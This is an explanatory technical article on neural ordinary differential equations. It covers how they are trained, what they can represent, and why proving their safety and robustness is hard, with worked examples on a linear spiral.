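# Neural ordinary differential equations as learned dynamical models, and the difficulty of verifying them

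## What a neural ODE is and what it means to verify one

A neural ordinary differential equation, or neural ODE, is a differential equation whose right-hand side is a trained neural network. A differential equation gives the rate at which some quantities change, and solving it gives their values at each later time. Scientists usually write the right-hand side from a theory of the system they are modelling, but in a neural ODE the network learns it from data. The name and most of the current interest date from *Neural Ordinary Differential Equations* (Chen, Rubanova and colleagues, 2018). *TNODEV* (Sayed, Meyer and Ghazel, 2026), which presents a verification tool of the same name, reports that neural ODEs have started to appear in controllers for safety-critical machines and in automated decision systems. To verify a neural ODE is to prove that it behaves acceptably from every starting point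 in some set, including those that were never tested.

### State, trajectory and flow

The *state* of a system is the list of numbers that describes it at one moment, such as the angle and speed of a pendulum. A *vector field* is a function f that assigns to each state a direction and speed of change. If x is the state and x' is its rate of change, the differential equation is x' = f(x, t), or x' = f(x) if f doesn't change over time. A *trajectory* is the path the state takes from a starting point as it follows the vector field. The *flow map* sends each starting state to the state its trajectory reaches after a given time.

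A linear spiral in the plane makes this concrete. Its state has two coordinates, which change as follows:

x₁' = −0.1·x₁ + 2·x₂

x₂' = −2·x₁ − 0.1·x₂

In matrix form this is x' = Ax, where A has rows (−0.1, 2) and (−2, −0.1). The entries 2 and −2 turn the state clockwise around the origin, and the −0.1 entries pull it slowly inwards. A network with a single linear layer can represent this field exactly, so the spiral counts as a very small neural ODE.

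At the point (1, 0) the equation gives a velocity of (−0.1, −2). Euler's method, the simplest way to compute a trajectory, treats the velocity as constant over a short time. With a step of 0.1 it moves the state to (1, 0) + 0.1·(−0.1, −2) = (0.99, −0.2). Unlike most equations, the spiral has an exact solution, which starting from (1, 0) is e^(−0.1t)·(cos 2t, −sin 2t) at time t. At t = 0.1 that is (0.9703, −0.1967), so the Euler step has an error of about 0.02. Ten steps of 0.01 reduce the error to about 0.002. The direction of the error in the single step of 0.1 is a bigger problem than its size, because the true state moves inwards, to a distance of 0.990 from the origin, while the computed state moves outwards, to 1.01.

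In practice, every neural ODE runs through a *solver*, a program that does this job with better formulas and adjustable steps. The spiral's exact flow map rotates the state clockwise by 2t radians and multiplies its distance from the origin by e^(−0.1t). One full turn takes about 3.14 time units and reduces that distance by 27%.

There is no such formula for a learned f, but each starting state still has exactly one trajectory if the network has finite weights and uses activation functions such as tanh or ReLU. Chen and colleagues point out that this follows from Picard's theorem. Two trajectories that start from different states can therefore never reach the same state at the same time, which limits what a neural ODE can represent.

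### How the network learns the vector field

Suppose someone knows the spiral's turning rate but not the strength of its inward pull, c. The true value of c is 0.1, and the first guess is 0.3. Starting from (1, 0), the model predicts a state 0.741 from the origin at t = 1, while the observed state is 0.905 from the origin in the same direction. If the loss is half the squared distance between the two states, its derivative with respect to c is 0.122. This is positive, so lowering c slightly reduces the loss. Subtracting the derivative from c gives 0.178, and repeating the step twice gives 0.121 and then 0.104.

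Training a neural ODE uses this same loop of predicting a trajectory, comparing it with the data and adjusting, with all the weights of a network in place of c. Kidger (2022), in *On Neural Differential Equations*, illustrates this with the standard epidemic model, in which theory supplies the equations and fitting supplies an infection rate and a recovery rate. Putting a network on the right-hand side changes how the modeller parameterises the vector field, but not the fitting procedure. One can also keep the textbook equations for predators and prey and add a network that learns only to correct their errors. Kidger also warns that neural ODEs are commonly confused with physics-informed neural networks, where the equation is known in advance and the network approximates its *solution*.

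The idea is much older than 2018. *Discrete- Vs. Continuous-Time Nonlinear Signal Processing of Cu Electrodissolution Data* (Rico-Martínez, Krischer and Kevrekidis, 1992) studied copper dissolving in phosphoric acid. As the applied voltage varies, the reaction goes from steady to oscillating to apparently chaotic, and back. Networks that mapped one measurement directly to the next often failed to reproduce this sequence because they were discrete in time. A network placed inside a simple solver reproduced it correctly.

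Two of the three later described the method with colleagues at Los Alamos in *Identification of Continuous-Time Dynamical Systems* (Farber, Lapedes and colleagues). They trained on measured states alone, without measured rates of change. In their example, a network with two hidden layers of five neurons was trained on 240 points, all on the repeating cycle of a standard oscillator. The network reproduced the cycle and also predicted the unstable resting point inside it, where it had no data. Extrapolating like this is attractive in a scientific model, but a learned vector field has a value everywhere, including where no measurement constrains it, and its prediction there could just as well have been wrong.

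### Two ways to get the gradient, and what they cost

The derivative is easy to compute for one unknown number, but computing it becomes the main technical difficulty of training when there are thousands of weights and the derivative must be taken through the solver.

One option is to differentiate through the solver. Its steps are ordinary arithmetic, so automatic differentiation can treat them as the layers of a very deep network and work backwards through them. This gives the exact gradient of what the solver computed, but the program has to keep the intermediate results of every step in memory.

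Chen and colleagues took the other route, the *adjoint method*, which comes from control theory. Define the adjoint a(t) as the derivative of the loss with respect to the state at time t: how much the loss would change if someone nudged the state at that moment. At the final time this is easy to compute from the gap between prediction and data. Going backwards from there, the adjoint follows a differential equation of its own,

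a' = −aᵀ · ∂f/∂x,

where ∂f/∂x is the Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives of the vector field with respect to the state. The gradient with respect to the weights θ is then the integral of aᵀ · ∂f/∂θ over the whole time span. Both formulas need the state along the way, and the method recomputes it by running the original equation backwards from its end point. So there is no need to store the trajectory.

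In the example with the unknown pull c, ∂f/∂c is −x. The product ax is constant along the trajectory and equals (0.741 − 0.905)·0.741 = −0.122. Integrating −ax over one time unit gives 0.122, the same derivative as before.

The memory saved depends on the problem but can be large. *Learning Networked Dynamical Systems via Neural ODE-based Graph Structure Inference* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares both methods on a simulated network of 100 particles joined by springs. The adjoint method needed 1,879 MiB of graphics memory and 5.4 seconds per pass through the data, while differentiating through the solver needed 15,954 MiB and 3.5 seconds. In one setting with sparser observations, differentiating through the solver ran out of memory on a 24 GB card, while the adjoint method used 1,873 MiB.

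So the adjoint method uses less memory but takes more time. The 2018 paper originally reported that the backward pass needed only about half as many evaluations of the network as the forward pass, which suggested that the method might save time as well. In 2026, Vanni and colleagues traced that figure to a logging bug, and the corrected ratio is about 0.8. Chen and colleagues still suggest that the adjoint method can require slightly less computation in their setting. By Kidger's operation count, however, it requires more (roughly five forward passes' worth of work against four), and it was slower in every case where Sun and colleagues could time both methods.

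A second drawback is that running the state backwards can produce wrong gradients, as *ANODE* (2019) argued. In the spiral example, the forward flow shrinks differences between states by e^(−0.1t), so running it backwards magnifies them. Over 10 time units a small error grows by a factor of 2.7, which is harmless. If the inward pull were 5 instead of 0.1, the factor would be e^50, or about 5·10²¹. Chen and colleagues had already acknowledged the risk but did not find it a problem in practice. That is believable for gently behaved flows like theirs, but it would be unwise to assume the same for a system that settles down fast.

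The usual remedy is checkpointing, which saves some states during the forward pass and recomputes only the stretches between them. *Adaptive Checkpoint Adjoint Method for Gradient Estimation in Neural ODE* (2020) records the forward trajectory for this reason, and *Diffeomorphic Optimization* (2026) calls checkpointing a practical choice for many neural ODE applications. *Lecture notes on rough paths and applications to machine learning* (2024) describes an alternative, solvers whose steps a program can undo exactly by algebra, which require some extra computation.

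Training on long trajectories still takes a lot of time and memory. *Physics-Embedded Neural ODEs for Learning Antagonistic Pneumatic Artificial Muscle Dynamics* (2026) reports training a model of air-driven artificial muscles by using checkpoints to differentiate through about 70,000 solver steps per recording. With 29 recordings, just compiling the program took 1.7 hours and 93 GiB of memory.

A verifier can work from the finished weights without knowing how they were trained, but the way training computes gradients affects what those weights fit. Differentiating through the solver fits the solver's output at the chosen step size to the data, whereas the adjoint method is meant to fit the exact solution of the ODE.

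### A model of a system, or a layer in a classifier

*Reachability Analysis of a General Class of Neural Ordinary Differential Equations* (Manzanas Lopez, Musau and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two uses of neural ODEs because they require different proofs.

The first use of a neural ODE is to model something that changes over time. Here t is real time, the user chooses how far ahead to predict, and the whole trajectory matters. Chen and colleagues tested this on 1,000 noisy spirals, half of them clockwise and half counter-clockwise. Given 30 irregularly timed points from each spiral, their model extrapolated with an error of 0.164, compared with 0.394 for a recurrent neural network, the standard tool for sequences at the time. The model is continuous, so irregular gaps between measurements are not a particular problem.

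The second job is to stand in for a stack of layers in a classifier. A residual network, a common type of image classifier, updates its internal state by x_next = x + f(x), and this is exactly an Euler step of size 1. Chen and colleagues replaced six such blocks with a single differential equation and got a test error of 0.42% on handwritten digits, against 0.41% for the residual network. Time has no physical meaning here. The designer fixes the final time before training, typically at 1, and the classifier reads off the state at that moment and ignores the path. (Kidger, for what it's worth, sees little to gain from neural ODEs in image classification and recommends ordinary networks.)

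For a classifier, a verifier needs the *reachable set* at the final time, meaning all the states that trajectories from the given starting set can occupy at that moment. For a model of a physical system, it normally needs the *reachable tube*, the union of the reachable sets over the whole time interval. On the spiral, for example, the trajectory from (1, 0) is at (0.73, 0) after one full turn, but it reaches x₂ = −0.93 on the way. If x₂ below −0.9 is dangerous, checking only the state at the end of the turn misses the danger.

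### Three things one might want to prove

A system is *safe* if no trajectory from a given starting set can reach an unsafe state. In this example, the starting set is the square of side 0.2 centred on (1, 0), and a state is unsafe if x₂ ≥ 0.9. According to the exact formula, the trajectory that climbs highest starts at the corner (1.1, −0.1) and peaks at x₂ = 0.878, so the system is safe, with a margin of about 0.02.

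*Robustness* means that small changes to the input don't change the output label. For example, we can use the spiral as a toy classifier that runs until t = 1 and returns "left" if x₁ is negative and "right" otherwise. Starting from (1, 0), it ends at x₁ = −0.377 and returns "left". Changing each input coordinate by up to 0.1 moves the final x₁ by at most 0.120, so the label stays the same. The label can change only once the permitted change to each coordinate reaches 0.314. Sayed and colleagues treat robustness as a special case of safety, where a state is safe if the correct label scores at least as high as every other label. The verifier has to show that the final state is always safe.

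A region is *invariant* if every trajectory that starts in it stays there forever. The disc of radius 1 around the origin is invariant because every trajectory of the spiral moves steadily closer to the origin. The square with corners at (±1, ±1) is not. At the point (1, 0.5) on its right-hand edge, x₁ is growing at a rate of 0.9, so the trajectory leaves the square, even though it eventually ends up near the origin. Invariance therefore depends on the region's shape as well as on the dynamics.

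All of these answers came from a formula that a trained network doesn't have. A verifier for a real neural ODE has to work with sets it can compute, usually *over-approximations*, which contain the true reachable set and some extra states. If the over-approximation contains no unsafe states, every trajectory is safe. If it does contain some, a real trajectory may reach them, or they may all be among the extra states. For the spiral, an enclosure with a maximum x₂ of 0.89 proves safety, but one with a maximum of 0.91 is inconclusive, even though the system is still safe.

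This is why the tool of Sayed and colleagues has three possible verdicts: safe, falsified (with a concrete counter-example) and unknown. A verifier is *sound* if it never declares an unsafe system safe, and *complete* if, given enough time, it settles every case. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always answers "unknown" is sound. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues call a computed set sound if it contains the output for every allowed input, and complete if it contains those outputs and no other points. Their method is sound but incomplete.

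### Why testing is not enough

The obvious alternative is to simulate many trajectories and look for failures, as Sayed and colleagues do before attempting any proof. Such a search can reveal a failure, but it can't prove that none exists.

Lowering the unsafe threshold on the spiral from 0.9 to 0.875 makes the system unsafe, but only about one starting state in 900 reaches the unsafe region, and all of these lie near a single corner of the square. A hundred random simulations will miss them nearly nine times out of ten. Simulating from the corners would catch this case, and Sayed and colleagues include corners among their samples. But the worst starting point is guaranteed to be a corner only because the spiral is linear. A neural network's vector field is nonlinear, so the worst starting point may be anywhere in the set.

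More samples shrink the gaps between tested points but cannot close them, because any square contains infinitely many starting states. Testing robustness has the same problem, with slightly altered inputs as the untested points. Invariance is even harder to test, because it is a claim about all times and a simulation has to stop at some time.

Simulations also test a solver's output rather than the exact solution. The Euler step from (1, 0) landed 1.01 from the origin, outside the unit disc, which wrongly suggests that the disc is not invariant under the exact equation. A proof can be about the exact solution of the learned equation, the numbers a solver produces, or the real system that supplied the data, and a result for one does not automatically hold for the others.

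A finite number of simulations can cover a whole set of starting states if there is a guarantee about the states in between, such as a bound on how far apart two trajectories can drift if they start close together. If the bound also allows for the solver's error, it can be combined with one computed trajectory to limit where all trajectories that start nearby can go. The main task in the proof is then to find the bound.

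## What a learned vector field can and cannot represent

A neural ODE can't represent some maps, however large the network is, because trajectories that start from different states never meet. Researchers get around this by adding to the basic equation, and each addition changes what a verifier must handle.

### Why trajectories cannot meet

The guarantee holds if the vector field f is *Lipschitz*, meaning that there is a number C such that the distance between f(x) and f(y) is never more than C times the distance between x and y. The smallest such C is the Lipschitz constant, which measures how steep the field can get. For the spiral, it is √4.01, or about 2. Networks with finite weights and tanh or ReLU activations are Lipschitz, so each starting state has only one trajectory, and that trajectory continues for all time.

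Without the condition, both guarantees can fail. The right-hand side of x' = √|x| is infinitely steep at 0, and a state that starts there can stay at 0 or follow t²/4. The right-hand side of x' = x² gets steeper without limit as x grows, and the trajectory that starts at 1 goes to infinity as t approaches 1.

*Augmented Neural ODEs* (Dupont, Doucet and Teh, 2019) uses the uniqueness of solutions to prove that trajectories can't cross. If two trajectories with different starting states reached the same state at the same time, solving the equation backwards from that state would have to lead to both starting states. This is impossible because the backward equation also has only one solution.

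If f doesn't depend on time, the equation is *autonomous*, and two trajectories that share a point, even at different times, must follow the same path, because what happens after a state doesn't depend on when the system reached it. *Dissecting Neural ODEs* (2020) points out that with a time-dependent field, two trajectories can pass through the same point, but only at different times.

In both cases the flow map sends different starting states to different final states. It is continuous, because states that start close enough together are still close after any fixed time. Running the equation backwards gives its inverse, which is continuous for the same reason. A map with these properties is a *homeomorphism*. It can stretch and bend a region, but it can't tear the region, glue parts of it together or make holes in it. It also maps the region's boundary onto the boundary of the region's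 image. The method in *Verifying Safety of Neural Networks from Topological Perspectives* (Liang, Ren and colleagues, 2023) therefore only has to follow the boundary of the set of starting states.

### A swap that no flow on a line can make

The simplest counterexample that Dupont and colleagues give is a function that sends 1 to −1 and −1 to 1. No neural ODE whose state is a single number can do this, because the trajectories that start at 1 and −1 would have to meet. The difference between them would change continuously from 2 to −2, so at some moment it would be zero. When Dupont and colleagues trained a neural ODE on this function, it sent every input to zero, the compromise with the smallest squared error.

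A residual network does not have this difficulty, since one block with f(x) = −2x computes x + f(x) = −x. The same block is an Euler step of size 1 for the equation x' = −2x, whose exact solution only shrinks x to 0.135x over that step. So a solver with a coarse step can produce crossing trajectories even though exact solutions never cross. *Approximation Capabilities of Neural ODEs and Invertible Residual Networks* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2019) uses a condition that rules this out: a residual block is invertible if its f has a Lipschitz constant below 1. An Euler step meets this condition when the step size times the Lipschitz constant of the field is below 1. On the spiral, any step up to 0.49 meets it.

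In higher dimensions a flow can't turn a shape into its mirror image. At time 0 the flow map is the identity, so its Jacobian determinant is 1. The determinant changes continuously and can't be zero, so it stays positive, whereas a reflection has determinant −1. The map that sends every x to −x has determinant 1 in even dimensions and −1 in odd ones. Norcliffe, Bodnar and colleagues (2020), in *On Second Order Behaviour in Augmented Neural ODEs*, describe how a neural ODE can represent this map in even dimensions by pairing the coordinates and rotating each pair by a half turn, which leaves one coordinate unpaired in odd dimensions. When they trained models on 50 random points, the loss rose and fell with the number of dimensions, much as this predicts.

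Classifiers have a related limitation when one class surrounds another. Dupont and colleagues consider a disc labelled −1 inside a ring labelled +1, with a linear function that predicts the label from the final state. The flow map sends the inner edge of the ring to a closed curve and the disc into the region inside that curve. If the whole curve lies on one side of a straight line, so does everything inside it, so no linear function can separate the two classes.

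A time-dependent field in the plane can't separate the whole disc from the whole ring with a linear readout, since the proof by Dupont and colleagues allows the field to depend on time. *Dissecting Neural ODEs* suggests that such a field can solve these tasks without extra dimensions, which may be true for a finite sample of points.

The difference between a sample and a whole region matters for verification. In experiments, a two-dimensional neural ODE eventually learned to separate points sampled from the disc and the ring by squeezing the disc's points through gaps between the ring's points. Such a model can classify every training point correctly, but by the theorem it must misclassify some other point in the disc or the ring.

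### How an extra dimension removes the obstacle

The swap is easy in the plane. Each input gets a second coordinate that starts at 0, so 1 becomes (1, 0) and −1 becomes (−1, 0). Both states then follow the spiral without its inward pull, x₁' = 2x₂ and x₂' = −2x₁. At t = π/4 both first coordinates are 0, which would be a collision on the line, but the second coordinates are −1 and 1. At t = π/2 the states are (−1, 0) and (1, 0), and dropping the second coordinate gives the exact swap. With the inward pull included, the first coordinates end at −0.85 and 0.85, and a final linear layer can rescale them.

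Dupont and colleagues call this *augmentation*. An augmented neural ODE appends zeros to each input and solves the equation in the larger space. With the disc and the ring, it lifts the disc out of the plane. On images, with equal numbers of weights, augmentation raised test accuracy from 96.4% to 98.2% on handwritten digits and from 53.7% to 60.6% on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs. (The digit classifier of Chen and colleagues did better still, but ordinary layers in front of its equation had already added dimensions.) The augmented flows were also simpler, so the solver needed about 50 evaluations of the network instead of 100 to reach the same loss on CIFAR-10. However, adding 100 channels to the digit images made the results worse.

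Zhang and colleagues show that 2p dimensions are enough to represent any homeomorphism h of a p-dimensional space. The first p coordinates move in a straight line from x to h(x). The other p hold a multiple of the displacement h(x) − x, which grows from zero and returns to zero at the end. If two paths cross in the original space, their displacements differ, so their extra coordinates differ too.

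An augmented neural ODE with p + r dimensions, followed by a linear layer, can represent a function with p inputs and r outputs, even if the function isn't invertible. The equation leaves the input x unchanged and gives the r extra coordinates the constant velocity F(x), where F is an ordinary network. After one unit of time, those coordinates contain F(x). Augmented neural ODEs therefore include ordinary networks as a special case, so a verifier that handles all augmented neural ODEs must also handle ordinary networks.

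Extra coordinates make verification harder mainly because they enlarge the state. They start at exactly zero, so they add no uncertainty at first, but the set of possible states soon spreads along them. In tests by Manzanas Lopez and colleagues on a model of a damped oscillator, the fastest method took 13 times as long with two extra coordinates.

### Models with velocity or energy built in

In mechanical systems, such as the artificial muscles and the particles on springs that researchers modelled in 2026, forces determine accelerations. A *second-order* neural ODE builds this in by using position and velocity as its state and having the network give only the acceleration. Paths can cross in ordinary space if their velocities differ, because the full states still differ. The swap then needs no force, because each point can start with a velocity of −2x divided by the available time and move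 in a straight line through the origin to −x.

An ordinary augmented model can learn such motion too, but Norcliffe and colleagues show that infinitely many different equations then fit equally well. In their experiments, the extra coordinates followed different paths after each random initialisation and didn't match the true velocity. A verifier checking a speed limit can get the velocity directly from a second-order model's coordinates, but has to compute it from an augmented model's vector field. However, if a second-order model uses a network to compute the starting velocity from the position, its starting set is a curved sheet in a space with twice as many dimensions as the position. A box around that sheet includes combinations of starting position and velocity that never occur.

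Some models also conserve energy by design. A *Hamiltonian* model learns a single function H(q, p) of position q and momentum p, and sets q' = ∂H/∂p and p' = −∂H/∂q. Along any trajectory, the rate of change of H is ∂H/∂q · ∂H/∂p − ∂H/∂p · ∂H/∂q, which is zero. For example, H = q² + p² gives q' = 2p and p' = −2q, which is the spiral without its inward motion. A Hamiltonian model cannot represent the full spiral, because the spiral shrinks areas by a factor of e^(−0.2t) and Hamiltonian flows preserve them. Kidger warns that residual networks with purely rotational vector fields lose flexibility in the same way.

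A conserved quantity H is very useful to a verifier. If the states with H ≤ c form a bounded region, no exact trajectory that starts in the region can leave it. This guarantee concerns the learned H, which may differ from the real energy, and the solver's output may violate it. On the pure rotation, for example, each Euler step of 0.1 increases the distance from the origin by 2%.

A model can also learn this structure without having it built in. In *Learning to evolve by matching velocities*, Farenga and Manzoni (2026) train models without a solver by joining consecutive observations with straight lines and fitting the vector field to the slopes at random points along them. On Hamiltonian benchmarks, their models preserved the conserved quantities, while models trained on whole trajectories did not. That is encouraging for prediction, but a verifier cannot base a proof on conservation observed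 in simulations.

### Models with encoders

Measurements often come at uneven times and don't show the full state. A *latent ODE* handles such data in three stages. An encoder network maps the measurements to a probability distribution over a hidden starting state. A solver integrates the learned differential equation forward in time from a sample of this distribution. A decoder network turns the hidden state at any moment into a predicted measurement.

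Chen and colleagues used a recurrent network as the encoder. *Latent ODEs for Irregularly-Sampled Time Series* (Rubanova, Chen and Duvenaud, 2019) replaced it with an encoder whose memory follows a differential equation between measurements and jumps at each new one. The new version extrapolated periodic curves far beyond the training interval, which the older version did poorly. The paper also modelled a simulated hopping robot as it tumbled to the ground, using a 15-dimensional hidden state for 14 measured quantities.

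For a latent model, the verifier's input is a series of measurements rather than a box of states. The encoder turns each series into a normal distribution, which doesn't rule out any hidden state, so a proof must either truncate the distribution or give a guarantee that holds only with a stated probability. It must also propagate sets through the encoder and the decoder, because the safety requirement is usually about the decoded quantities. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues can handle ordinary layers before and after the differential equation, as well as augmented and second-order models. In 2022 they left latent models and models driven by an input signal to future work.

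### Models driven by a signal

Many systems respond to external inputs, such as a steering command or a gust of wind. They can be modeled as x' = f(x, u(t)), where u is the input signal. Non-crossing then holds only between trajectories with the same signal. In a related form, the *neural controlled differential equation*, the state responds to the signal's rate of change. Kidger mentions this form as another possible encoder for latent ODEs.

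A verifier must consider every signal the system might receive, as well as every starting state. Suppose a disturbance of at most 0.02 in either direction is added to the spiral's second equation. For trajectories that start in the usual square, a disturbance that switches direction at the worst moments raises the highest x₂ from 0.878 to 0.904, past the limit of 0.9. A constant disturbance of the same size doesn't push x₂ past the limit, so testing only constant inputs would miss the failure.

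*Liquid time-constant networks*, which engineers use as controllers, are a special case of neural ODEs. Each neuron's state x follows x' = −x/τ + g·(A − x), where τ is a positive time constant, A is a learned level, and g is a nonnegative network output that depends on the state and the input. A larger g makes the neuron respond faster, so its effective time constant, τ/(1 + τg), varies with the input.

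If A is positive, x can't fall below 0, because its velocity there is gA, or rise above A, because its velocity there is −A/τ. The interval from 0 to A is therefore invariant for every input, and a verifier gets this bound without computing anything. But the verifier can learn little from the bound about the vehicle that the network is steering. To learn more, it has to follow the controller and the vehicle together, since each affects the other.

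### What universal approximation guarantees

A universal approximation theorem states that some class of models can approximate any function of a certain kind as closely as desired. *Universal Approximation Property of Neural Ordinary Differential Equations* (Teshima, Tojo and colleagues, 2020) proves one for smooth invertible maps with smooth inverses. On any compact (closed and bounded) set, the paper's model can bring the error below any chosen level at every point. The model applies several flows in a row, then an invertible affine map (a linear map plus a shift). This doesn't contradict the impossibility of the swap, because on a line the final affine map can do the swapping.

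An earlier theorem covers all continuous maps but bounds only an average of the error. As Teshima and colleagues note, a model can meet such a bound and still be badly wrong on a small region. The bound would therefore not help in the safety example with the lowered threshold, where only one starting state in 900 was unsafe. *Approximation properties of neural ODEs* (2025) proves a stronger result, which bounds the error at every point, for all continuous functions on compact sets, using a neural ODE between two affine layers.

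For models of physical systems, the error along the whole trajectory matters. Farenga and Manzoni assume a sufficiently smooth true vector field, a compact set of starting states and a finite time T. They prove that for any tolerance ε, there is a network whose trajectories from all those starting states stay within ε of the true ones up to time T. For an n-dimensional state, their bound on the number of weights grows like ε^(−(n+1)). With a two-dimensional state, making ε ten times smaller therefore raises the bound by a factor of about 1,000.

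The theorem covers times only up to T, and longer horizons are harder. Li and Matzakos (2026), in *Long-Time Trajectory Approximation via SA-NODEs*, study neural ODEs in which time enters only through the biases. The known upper bound on these models' error grows double exponentially with the horizon, but nobody has shown that the error itself must grow that fast. When they trained a single network on a pendulum, its error grew like e^(0.39t), doubling about every 1.8 time units. They can keep the error within a fixed tolerance by dividing the horizon into short windows and resetting the model to the true state at the start of each, but this requires measuring that state while the model is in use.

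These theorems establish that a good network exists, but not that training will find it, and they don't cover how a trained network behaves away from its data. Farenga and Manzoni prove that even perfect knowledge of the velocities along the observed trajectories determines the vector field only at the states those trajectories visit.

Suppose all the data come from motion around the unit circle, as in the spiral without its inward pull. If Rx is the field for this rotation and r is the distance from the origin, then the fields Rx, Rx − (r² − 1)x and Rx + (r² − 1)x are identical on the circle, so all three fit the data perfectly. A state starting at (1.1, 0), just outside the circle, stays at distance 1.1 from the origin forever under the first field, moves back towards the circle under the second, and moves outwards without limit under the third. A network can approximate any of these fields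 on a compact set. A verifier can prove which of these behaviours the trained network has, but that doesn't establish how the real system behaves.

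## How fast nearby trajectories separate

The simplest bound on how far apart two trajectories can drift needs only the Lipschitz constant of the vector field, but it is usually too loose to be useful. A sharper bound uses the logarithmic norm of the Jacobian and can show that trajectories approach each other. Both numbers are hard to compute reliably for a trained network.

### Two bounds on the same distance

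Let x(t) and y(t) be two trajectories of the same equation, and let d(t) be the distance between them. Over a short time h they move by about h·f(x) and h·f(y), so d grows by at most h·|f(x) − f(y)|. By the definition of the Lipschitz constant L, this is at most h·L·d, and therefore d' ≤ L·d. Now multiply d by e^(−Lt). The product changes at the rate e^(−Lt)·(d' − L·d), which is never positive, so it never rises above its initial value d(0). Hence

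d(T) ≤ e^(LT)·d(0).

This is a form of Grönwall's inequality. For the spiral, L is √4.01, or about 2.0025, so over 10 time units the bound allows the distance to grow by a factor of about 5·10⁸. The actual distance shrinks to 37% of its initial value.

The bound is so far off because it counts the whole difference in velocity as separation. On the spiral, nearly all of that difference is at right angles to the line joining the two states, so it turns the line without lengthening it. Only the part along the line changes the distance. If e = x − y, then

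d' = e·(f(x) − f(y)) / d.

For the spiral, f(x) − f(y) = Ae, where e = x − y. The terms 2e₁e₂ and −2e₁e₂ cancel in e·Ae, which leaves −0.1·d², with d the length of e. Since d·d' = e·Ae, d' is exactly −0.1·d, and over 10 time units the distance shrinks to exp(−1), or about 0.37, of its initial value.

The *logarithmic norm* generalises this calculation. For a matrix J, the logarithmic 2-norm μ(J) is the largest value of v·Jv over all vectors v of length 1, which equals the largest eigenvalue of (J + Jᵀ)/2. If f is nonlinear, f(x) − f(y) equals the average Jacobian along the straight line from y to x, multiplied by x − y. So if μ of the Jacobian is at most m throughout a convex region that contains both trajectories, then d(T) ≤ e^(mT)·d(0). If m is negative, the field is *contracting*, which means that all trajectories approach one another exponentially.

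Textbooks usually define μ(J) as the limit of (‖I + hJ‖ − 1)/h as h shrinks to zero. The matrix I + hJ is one Euler step for x' = Jx, so the quotient measures growth per unit of time over a single step. On the spiral it is 0.1 for h = 0.1, −0.08 for h = 0.01 and −0.098 for h = 0.001. (The positive value at h = 0.1 is the outward drift of the Euler step from the first section.)

The choice of bound matters for the toy classifier, which starts at (1, 0) and returns "left" because x₁ is −0.377 at t = 1. Changing each input coordinate by up to 0.1 moves the starting state by at most 0.141. By the logarithmic norm, the final state then moves by at most 0.905·0.141 = 0.128, which is too little to change the label, so a single trajectory and this bound are enough to prove robustness to these changes. The Lipschitz bound allows the final state to move by 1.05, so it can't rule out a different label.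 The logarithmic norm can certify changes of up to 0.294 per coordinate and the Lipschitz constant up to 0.036, while the exact limit is 0.314.

The result also depends on the norm used to measure distance. In the ∞-norm, which takes the largest coordinate difference, the logarithmic norm is the largest row total, where each row's total is its diagonal entry plus the absolute values of its other entries. The spiral gives −0.1 + 2 = 1.9, which allows growth by a factor of 1.8·10⁸ over 10 time units, even though the same field contracts in another norm.

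### Why the rate of a trained network is hard to know

The usual training loss depends only on the model's outputs for the training data, so it doesn't penalise a steep Jacobian. Training a classifier can even encourage the model to expand distances, since it has to separate similar images with different labels. *Improving the robustness of neural ODEs with minimal weight perturbation* (De Marinis, Guglielmi and colleagues, 2025) notes that standard gradient training generally doesn't keep the rate moderate.

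*Approximation properties of neural ODEs* estimates how far nearby trajectories can separate in a model that classifies handwritten digits. The model runs the equation x' = σ(Ax + b) for one time unit between two linear layers. Its Jacobian is DA, where D is a diagonal matrix of slopes of the activation function σ, all between 0.1 and 1. The largest logarithmic norm of DA found over all choices of D was about 4.65, so the flow can magnify a difference by a factor of up to e^4.65, or about 104.6. The first linear layer can magnify it further.

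That factor is only an upper bound on the separation, but the model was fragile in practice. The test used the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), an attack that shifts every pixel by the same small amount in whichever direction raises the loss. Accuracy fell from 97.7% on clean images to 74.7% for shifts of 0.04 and 6.2% for shifts of 0.12.

The system x' = σ(Ax) shows why such a rate is hard to compute. Here A is the spiral's matrix, and the activation function σ has slope 1 for positive inputs and 0.1 for negative ones. Where σ has the same slope for both components of Ax, the field still contracts. Where one slope is 1 and the other is 0.1, the entries 2 and −2 no longer cancel, and the logarithmic norm rises to 0.85.

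The rate is a convex function of the slopes, so its maximum is always at a combination of extreme slopes. Two neurons have only four such combinations to check, but the digit classifier's 64 neurons have about 1.8·10¹⁹. Researchers instead use a gradient search, which can stop at a local maximum. In a 3-by-3 example from De Marinis and colleagues, two different combinations satisfy the stopping test. The search gives only a lower bound on the maximum, while a proof requires an upper bound, so the digit classifier's true maximum could be above 4.65.

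There may also be no state that produces the worst combination of slopes, which would make the rate too pessimistic. A verifier can rule out impossible combinations given a region that the trajectories stay in, but the bound was meant to help find that region.

The Lipschitz constant is no easier to compute. Multiplying the norms of the layers gives a quick upper bound, but often a very loose one. Kuang and Lin (2026), in *Incremental stability in p=1 and p=∞*, point out that approximating the constant of a general network to arbitrary accuracy is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case.

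### The claim that neural ODEs are inherently robust

Some early experiments suggested that neural ODEs resist attacks without special training. *On Robustness of Neural Ordinary Differential Equations* (Yan, Du and colleagues, 2019) compared classifiers containing a neural ODE with convolutional networks of about the same size. On photographs of house numbers, under an FGSM attack of 5/255 per pixel, the neural ODE classified 43.0% of the images correctly and the convolutional network 13.7%.

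They also trained both kinds of model on noisy images and attacked them with projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small gradient steps and is stronger than FGSM. On handwritten digits, the neural ODE had 13.0% accuracy under the largest attack, compared with 0.0% for the convolutional network. On a ten-class set of larger photographs, their accuracies differed by only about one percentage point.

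Yan and colleagues attributed the advantage to the fact that trajectories can't cross. On a line, a slightly perturbed state stays between the trajectories of its two neighbours, so it ends between their final states. But robustness requires the gap between trajectories to stay small, and non-crossing doesn't ensure that. Trajectories of x' = 5x never cross, yet the distance between any two of them grows 148-fold in one time unit. The argument also doesn't extend to higher dimensions, where two curves can't enclose a third.

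The same paper proposed a more robust version called TisODE. It removes the field's dependence on time and penalizes how much the state would move between time T, when the classifier reads its output, and time 2T. If a perturbation pushes the input forward along its own trajectory, the perturbed state reaches the original output before time T, and the penalty limits how far past it the state goes. The argument doesn't cover perturbations in any other direction. The gains were small. On digits, accuracy rose from 71.5% to 75.7% under one FGSM attack and from 13.0% to 13.2% under the strongest PGD attack.

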